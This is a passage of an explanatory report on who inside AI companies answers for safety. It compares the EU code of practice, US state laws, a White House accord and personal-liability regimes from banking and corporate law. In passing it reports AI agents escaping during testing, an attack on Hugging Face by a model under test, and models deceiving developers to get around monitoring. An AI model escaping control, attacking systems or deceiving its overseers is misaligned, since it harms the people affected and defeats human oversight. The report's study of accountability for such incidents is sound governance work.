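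| Review of redacted reports, as in METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports | Whether the hidden passages support the public conclusions | Whether staff failed to mention a problem that the reviewer didn't know to ask about |
| Embedded assessment, as in OpenAI's programme | How models, tests and monitors perform in the areas the company opens up | Whether managers follow the company's own rules, unless the agreement covers their decisions |

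## What do laws and agreements require?

None of the main laws on advanced AI in Europe or the United States requires a company to name a person who can stop a launch. The European Union's code of practice comes closest because it describes four kinds of responsibility and the people who should hold them. California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to write their own rules and follow them. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors and board committees, but nobody can enforce it.

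### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control. It says little about how a company should organise itself to do this. The detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments, and the eighth is about who is responsible. A company that signs the code agrees to allocate four responsibilities:

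- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. It should belong to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It should belong to the senior executives who run research or products, who pass parts of it down to their managers.
- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them, for instance by carrying out risk assessments. At least one senior executive should do this, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or products.
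- Assurance means telling the board, or the independent body, whether the whole system is adequate. It should belong to someone such as a head of internal audit, with a team and outside help where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. It makes the head of research responsible for the risks that research creates, so they can't leave those risks to the safety department.

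Even for signatories, the code's allocation of responsibilities is only a recommendation. A company that follows it is presumed to have defined responsibilities properly. A company can divide them differently to suit its structure, but it then has to show that its division is clear. Small companies may give oversight to a single director.

The people with these responsibilities must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and the company's management bodies must oversee how it allocates them. Including computing power is useful, given what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. The code sets no minimum, but a regulator could ask a signatory to say who decided that the amount was appropriate.

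Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists possible signs of one, such as leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, and pay and promotion that don't reward excessive risk-taking. Another is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, so a company could get a bad survey result and still argue on other grounds that its culture was healthy.

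The code also gives the EU's AI Office information that the public doesn't have. A signatory must give the office an unredacted copy of its framework, including how it has allocated responsibility. For each model it puts on the market, it must explain how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed its framework and record any failures and the reasons for them. But the code requires a report on a model only if the company releases it, so OpenAI did not have to submit one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved.

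### How OpenAI's roles fit the code

OpenAI has signed the code, and its publicly known management structure fits some of the four roles better than others. For EU purposes, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight to the board of its Irish company, although the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be the obvious choice. A subsidiary's board can't normally give orders to its parent company, so the Irish directors might have to rely on the SSC to hold back a model that worried them.

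Responsibility seems to lie with Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the managers below him. OpenAI's September guidelines likewise make the managers in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case.

Support and monitoring is the hardest role to match. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, does much of this work, but she reports to Mia Glaese, whose job also covers research and who therefore doesn't meet the code's condition that the monitoring executive have no responsibility for research. Jain might meet it if she counts as a member of senior management, although her own department trains models as well as testing them. OpenAI could name somebody else or argue that its structure meets the commitment in another way, though its merger of safety and research in July 2026 made that argument harder to make.

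Assurance is also limited. OpenAI is not known to have an internal audit team for AI safety, and its four outside assessors study models, tests and monitors, not whether managers follow the company's procedures. Other AI companies may have the same gap. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this kind of internal assurance has received much less attention than external evaluations and safety frameworks.

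Anthropic, another signatory, has a similar problem with monitoring, because its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, has also helped lead its research. Neither case proves a breach, since the AI Office may have accepted an explanation that the companies haven't published.

### Who has signed, and what Brussels has done

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It must still comply with the AI Act but can show this another way, and it has not promised to keep risk monitoring separate from research. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

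The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

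So far, the office has only asked questions. In late August it sent its first requests for information, about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

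Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In her published remarks, she doesn't mention asking which managers were responsible. The AI Office could also ask that, since the code requires signatories to decide in advance who manages the response to a serious incident.

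*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and lawyers disagree, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the main model in the Hugging Face attack. But under the code, companies should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and Virkkunen interprets the rules the same way. If the narrower reading is right, the EU's most detailed rules on responsibility may not apply to the stage when the worst known incident happened.

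Three civil society groups want the AI Office to go further, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims and to be ready to impose fines and remove models from the market.

### California's SB 53

California lets AI companies choose which roles oversee safety. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices it uses to make sure its safety processes are followed. A developer is "large" if it trains models using more than a set amount of computing power and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company could meet this requirement by describing a powerful safety committee or by stating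 that the chief executive makes all safety decisions.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers' frameworks to cover risks from models that only staff use. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must review their frameworks every year and, if they make an important change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

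Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it under SB 53. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on older, general laws.

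Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, through a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The company pays the penalty.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The final version follows the same core template as California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, less time than California allows, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

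An earlier version of the New York bill would have required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and its maximum penalties were ten times as high. California's template does not require developers to designate anyone. New York also dropped a clause on independent audits after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

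Illinois kept an audit clause in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Any large developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) points out that neither California nor New York imposes an equivalent duty. Most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

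Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three states' laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer.

The Illinois audit checks a company against its own framework. If the framework requires the head of safety to review every model before release, the auditor can ask for the records of the last five reviews and report any that took place after launch. If the framework doesn't give the head of safety any role, the auditor has nothing to check on that point. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The audit is an improvement on self-reporting, but an auditor could still approve a company that carefully follows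 a weak framework.

The company also hires the auditor. The experiment with factories in Gujarat showed that this arrangement can produce false reports even when the auditor only has to measure smoke. An independent body could choose the auditor instead, but the main public descriptions of SB 315 say only that the developer must retain one.

Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, are about auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The register would make it easier to find out who had audited a company and whether anyone had complained about them. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify developers, who could then use the certificate in their defence if sued over harm. This defence would give developers a reason to seek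 certification, but also to prefer the most lenient certifier. Neither proposal required developers to be audited.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

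1. They monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether that monitoring works and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own check.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider.

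On paper, the accord calls for more structure than any of the three state laws. It would probably change most at companies such as xAI and Meta, whose published frameworks say little about who supervises managers. An outside report that goes to a board committee also gives directors evidence that managers didn't write. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company can therefore decide how demanding its check will be.

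The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he described the approach as corporate "self-policing". A company that ignored it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. It might also face one indirect legal risk, since a state could sue it for deceiving customers if it falsely told them that an independent auditor had checked its controls.

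The signatories have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

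OpenAI is further along than some of the others, since it already has the SSC and four outside assessors. METR's proposed study of OpenAI's monitors would come closest to the check the accord describes. Anthropic already works with METR. The December announcement doesn't name any company's auditor, so the public can't yet tell whether the signatories will choose demanding auditors.

### How the rules compare

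| Rule | Does it require a named role? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The code sets out four responsibilities for signatories; the Act itself does not | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The company |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the framework must describe internal governance | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | The company |
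| New York's RAISE Act | No, if it follows California's template on this point | Oversight office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Independent auditor each year from 2028; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The company |
| White House accord | An internal team and a board committee | Outside auditor or evaluator | None | Nobody |

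All the financial penalties fall on companies. Whether the law could reach the executives who made a decision is a separate question.

### A duty to publish and a duty to follow

A company's framework might promise a safety review before staff use any new model, and managers might skip the review for one model to save time. If the law only requires the company to publish a framework, the company has complied by posting it on its website. To act over the skipped review, a state would have to show that the company had misled people. If the law also requires the company to follow its framework, skipping the review is itself a violation.

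California law requires a large developer to "write, implement" and publish a framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its framework. New York and Illinois adopted the same approach, and Illinois will also require an auditor. The EU code requires signatories to implement their frameworks and give them to the AI Office in full, but the public may see only a summary. The accord doesn't require companies to publish a framework.

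Requiring companies to follow their own safety policies gives them a reason to promise less. A lawyer who expects an audit may change "we will review every model" to "we will conduct reviews as appropriate", which is much harder to break. A company can also remove a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. California's law would require the company to publish and explain such a change, but not to keep the promise.

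The EU code limits this problem by specifying some of a framework's contents, including who is responsible for what. A state could do the same without deciding how a company should be run, by requiring the framework to name the office-holder who approves each release, the body that can overrule them, and the person who can stop a test. An Illinois auditor could then check those names against records of actual decisions.

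## Could named executives be made personally answerable?

Unlike the main AI laws, some other laws can hold individual managers liable as well as companies. British regulators can fine a named bank manager who fails to take reasonable steps, American chief executives risk prison if they knowingly certify false accounts, and shareholders of a Delaware company can sue directors who ignored a critical risk.

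### A named manager for each risk

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn explains that regulators found it hard to pinpoint who was responsible because committees had made the decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, tries to solve this problem of many hands by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. A regulator approves the person who holds each senior post. That person has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to prevent the bank from breaking the rules in their area. If they don't, the regulator can fine or ban them.

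The government had planned to presume managers responsible unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. According to Mondaq's *Individual accountability*, it dropped that plan before the regime started, and the regulator now has to prove that a manager did not take such steps. Managers still need good records, because an investigator will ask what they did and why.

Carlos Abarca's case shows what this means for someone in charge of technology. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but many customers couldn't use their accounts online, by phone or in branches. The failures affected 1.9 million people, and TSB took until December to resolve them.

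Abarca's statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the sister company that built the platform and relied on suppliers of its own. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what he did in the last weeks:

1. On 5 April, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of four critical suppliers had not yet confirmed that it was prepared.
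2. On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". He did not attach the letter.
3. He did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances. The bank decided to go ahead the next day.

The regulator objected that Abarca had passed on "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" without enough checking. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in an earlier postponement of the migration. It set the fine at 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30 per cent because he settled, which left £81,620. TSB's own fines came to £48.7 million, according to MoneyAge's *Former TSB chief information officer fined by PRA*.

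Abarca was at fault, even though he didn't write the faulty code, because his job was to find out whether the supplier was ready before he reassured the directors. In the imaginary AI launch with ten teams, the equivalent would be an executive who tells the board that the safety tests are complete without asking which version of the model the biology team tested.

### How often regulators punish bankers

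Penalties under the regime are rare. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's other main financial regulator, opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. It fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. The regime covered about 7,000 senior bankers when it began, according to Reuters Events' *Senior managers feel the heat as government changes accountability regime*. Even if each of the 34 investigations had concerned a different one of those bankers, only about one in 200 would have been investigated.

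The pace has been uneven since. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reported 47 open investigations of senior managers in April 2022 and predicted more fines. But the FCA opened only 12 new cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024, according to figures that the law firm HSF Kramer obtained. Another law firm, Ashurst, found that the FCA had opened seven more by the end of July 2025, including three into chief executives.

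A regime can change behaviour without many fines. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that the rules had produced "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk", according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. It found less evidence of change among other staff. The survey is weak evidence because the managers were describing their own conduct to their trade body, and there was no comparison group. The small number of fines could mean that managers are careful or that regulators find these cases hard to prove.

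### Signing for the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have set up and evaluated controls that bring important information to them. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If they do it wilfully, the maximum penalties rise to 20 years and $5 million.

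The word "knowingly" makes a criminal case difficult. At HealthSouth, a hospital company, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A civil judge, applying a lower standard of proof, later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

The research on Sarbanes-Oxley is better than that on the British regime, but it covers the whole Act, so it can't isolate the effect of the signed certificates. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared American companies' accounts from before and after 2002. They found that manipulation through accounting estimates had been rising since 1987 and fell after the Act, while manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research to reach a profit target, increased. Managers seem to have moved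 partly to methods that the certificates don't cover. In a 2014 review of more than 120 papers, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that there was only weak evidence that the Act was the cause.

An AI company's managers could respond in a similar way. If they had to certify the test results for every released model, they might release fewer models and keep more for internal use, which wouldn't require certification.

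### Directors who never asked

Delaware's courts developed their rule on oversight in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under that rule, directors can be personally liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The person suing must show bad faith, so an honest mistake is not enough. For years judges dismissed nearly all of these claims early.

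*Marchand v. Barnhill* made oversight claims against directors more realistic in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Tests had found the bacteria in its plants for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for getting reports on it. The company argued that its managers had dealt with food regulators, but Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. It said food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable, and the case settled for $60 million.

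In January 2023 a Delaware judge confirmed that officers have a duty of oversight too. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of personnel, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must normally gather information and report warning signs within their own area, so a head of personnel isn't expected to monitor food safety. But officers may still have to report a sufficiently serious warning from outside their area to someone who can act on it.

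OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the doctrine already applies to them. An AI developer's control of its models is surely mission critical. But OpenAI's directors have a Safety and Security Committee that receives reports, which gives them a good defence even if the committee asked poor questions. Executives who received a specific warning, as some did before the attack on Hugging Face, may be more exposed to liability. A shareholder would still have to show that those executives acted in bad faith and did not merely misjudge the risk.

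The money also goes mainly to the company, because the shareholders sue on its behalf, and the people at fault may not pay it themselves. When Boeing's directors faced a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes, their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. By contrast, the FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff.

### Proposals for AI executives

The AI proposal closest to Sarbanes-Oxley was an early version of California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to certify every year that they had followed the bill's safety requirements. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024.

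After the incidents of 2026, politicians began to propose criminal penalties. Congressman Ro Khanna said people who create an AI that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, Graham reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill would make a developer liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy as saying the bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time".

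Giorgos Tsetis, who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, also wants personal consequences for AI leaders who release a system they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems (*Giorgos Tsetis*, 2026). He points out that an AI executive can be personally responsible for misstating revenue but not for a decision that contributes to a large cyberattack. He doesn't want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the law should be civil or criminal. He previously ran a company that sold hair-growth supplements, and says that personal liability made him look for risks that weren't on the safety checklist. These laws are supposed to have that effect, though this is only one person's account of his own conduct.

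Most of the other proposals still put the duty on the company:

- The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that wilful violations of such an order would be criminal, but it doesn't mention a certificate from an executive.
- Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. This helps victims, who can't see inside the company, but it doesn't identify who made the decision.
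- Anthropic has proposed that companies certify that they follow their own safety frameworks. The duty to certify falls on the company.

OpenAI's September guidelines make responsibility more personal, since senior managers would have to approve the safety case for a training run. This is close to executive sign-off, but the managers would answer to their own company. The decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would name the decision's owner, who supplied the evidence, and who challenged it. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary without the names of the people who had objected.

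Britain already makes named senior managers at banks answerable for how their banks use AI, but nobody at the companies that develop it has a similar duty. Regulators asked whether banks should have a separate senior manager responsible for AI, and the feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability*. The responsibility therefore stays with existing senior managers, one of whom may have to explain to the regulator why a chatbot misled the bank's customers.

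### Pay tied to safety

A company can make executives answerable through their pay without waiting for a law. In 2024, after a series of security failures, Microsoft decided that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus, which came to $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million that year, mostly because of shares. A modest safety bonus won't outweigh shares that gain value when a model launches on time.

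What a bonus rewards matters as much as its size. A bonus for a year without incidents rewards managers who don't look for any. Companies would be safer rewarding managers who, for example, finish the required tests before launch and report problems promptly. They could also withhold part of the bonus for several years, because a model's faults may appear long after its release.

Banks have tried versions of personal accountability for executives, with little proof of success. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* examines whether six large British banks responded to limits on bonuses by raising other pay. Another study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), notes at the outset that no empirical evidence showed pay restrictions to be either necessary or sufficient to reduce banks' risk.

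### A statement for a head of safety

Anthropic's policy makes its Responsible Scaling Officer "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", a phrase quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. That is too broad to judge anyone by, because almost any serious failure could be the officer's fault. A British-style statement would be narrower. For a head of safety, it might read:

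> The head of safety is responsible for the tests and safeguards the company relies on when it trains, uses or releases a model covered by its safety framework. Before each decision to train, use or release such a model, she must state in writing to the board's safety committee which version her staff tested, which required tests are unfinished, how she checked evidence from other teams, and whether the model meets the framework. She must maintain a system for reporting to her any sign that a model has acted outside its permitted limits, and must tell the committee within 24 hours of learning of one. If the chief executive overrules her written objection, she is not responsible for the decision to proceed.

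It would be unfair to enforce this against someone who lacked the powers to comply:

| What she must do | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Confirm which version her staff tested | Access to every team's records, and a rule that nobody changes the model after testing without telling her |
| Check other teams' evidence | Enough staff and computing power to repeat important tests |
| Refuse to confirm that a model is ready | A rule that the launch waits until she confirms or the chief executive overrules her in writing |
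| Warn the committee within 24 hours | Direct access to its members, without a manager's approval |
| Do any of this when it is unwelcome | A rule that only the committee can approve her dismissal |

OpenAI's published documents give its head of safety few of these powers. It would be fair to hold her answerable for the accuracy of what she tells the directors, but not for a launch she can't delay.

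After the Hugging Face attack, an investigator applying the statement would ask whether the head of safety had given staff a clear way to report the message board they saw in May, and whether she had checked that they used that reporting route. She would not automatically be to blame just because agents escaped. The statement of whoever could approve a restart would cover the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

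### Scapegoats, paperwork and candidates

A named person is also convenient to blame. Executives could set an impossible deadline, let the head of safety sign, and dismiss her when something went wrong. As far as is known, regulators fined only one TSB executive, Abarca, over the migration, although many people worked on it. To guard against this, the people above the head of safety should have statements too, and the chief executive's should cover the safety budget, the launch schedule and every decision to overrule her. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that reviewers judge the decision by what people knew at the time and examine the institution around it. They warn that if reviewers look only at outcomes, managers will behave like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

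Personal liability can also produce a lot of defensive paperwork. At TSB, suppliers reassured SABIS, SABIS reassured Abarca, and Abarca reassured the board, so each recipient had a document to cite. An AI company could easily create the same chain between its testing teams and its directors. The regulator decided that getting a letter is not a reasonable step if nobody checks its contents. That should discourage empty assurances, though some executives will respond by collecting longer documents.

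Managers who are liable only for dangers they know about also have a reason not to commission tests that would reveal them. The phrase "had reason to know" in Hawley and Murphy's bill and a duty to maintain a system for finding problems both reduce that incentive.

Personal liability might make the job hard to fill. Few people are qualified, and a researcher who can earn as much by training models may not want to risk a fine or a prison sentence. Bankers' pay rules raised a similar worry about recruitment, but evidence is lacking on whether it was justified. OpenAI left its top preparedness post empty for months even though it carried no such liability. Some candidates might find the job more attractive if it came with the powers in the table, since several safety leaders have left complaining that they had too little influence. The threat of prison is more likely to deter careful people,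 which is a good reason to reserve it for lies and deliberate concealment.

### Reasonable steps when the science is unsettled

Accountants have detailed standards for what a company's accounts must show, but AI researchers don't agree on how to prove that a model isn't deceiving them. A court might therefore have to decide what a reasonable head of safety would have done when experts disagreed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety documentation based on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and health care. Such records would at least show what the company knew and which alternatives it considered.

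Companies couldn't defend themselves just by showing that their competitors were equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judge held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

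Many reasonable steps don't depend on unsettled science. Staff can test the version they intend to release, read the alerts from their monitors, and find out why an agent took control of a system before they restart the test. The British regulator asked whether Abarca's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, a standard that leaves room for disagreement where the science is unsettled. If competent heads of safety would have disagreed about whether a deception test was good enough, one who made an honest judgement and explained it to the board at the time should not be fined for it.
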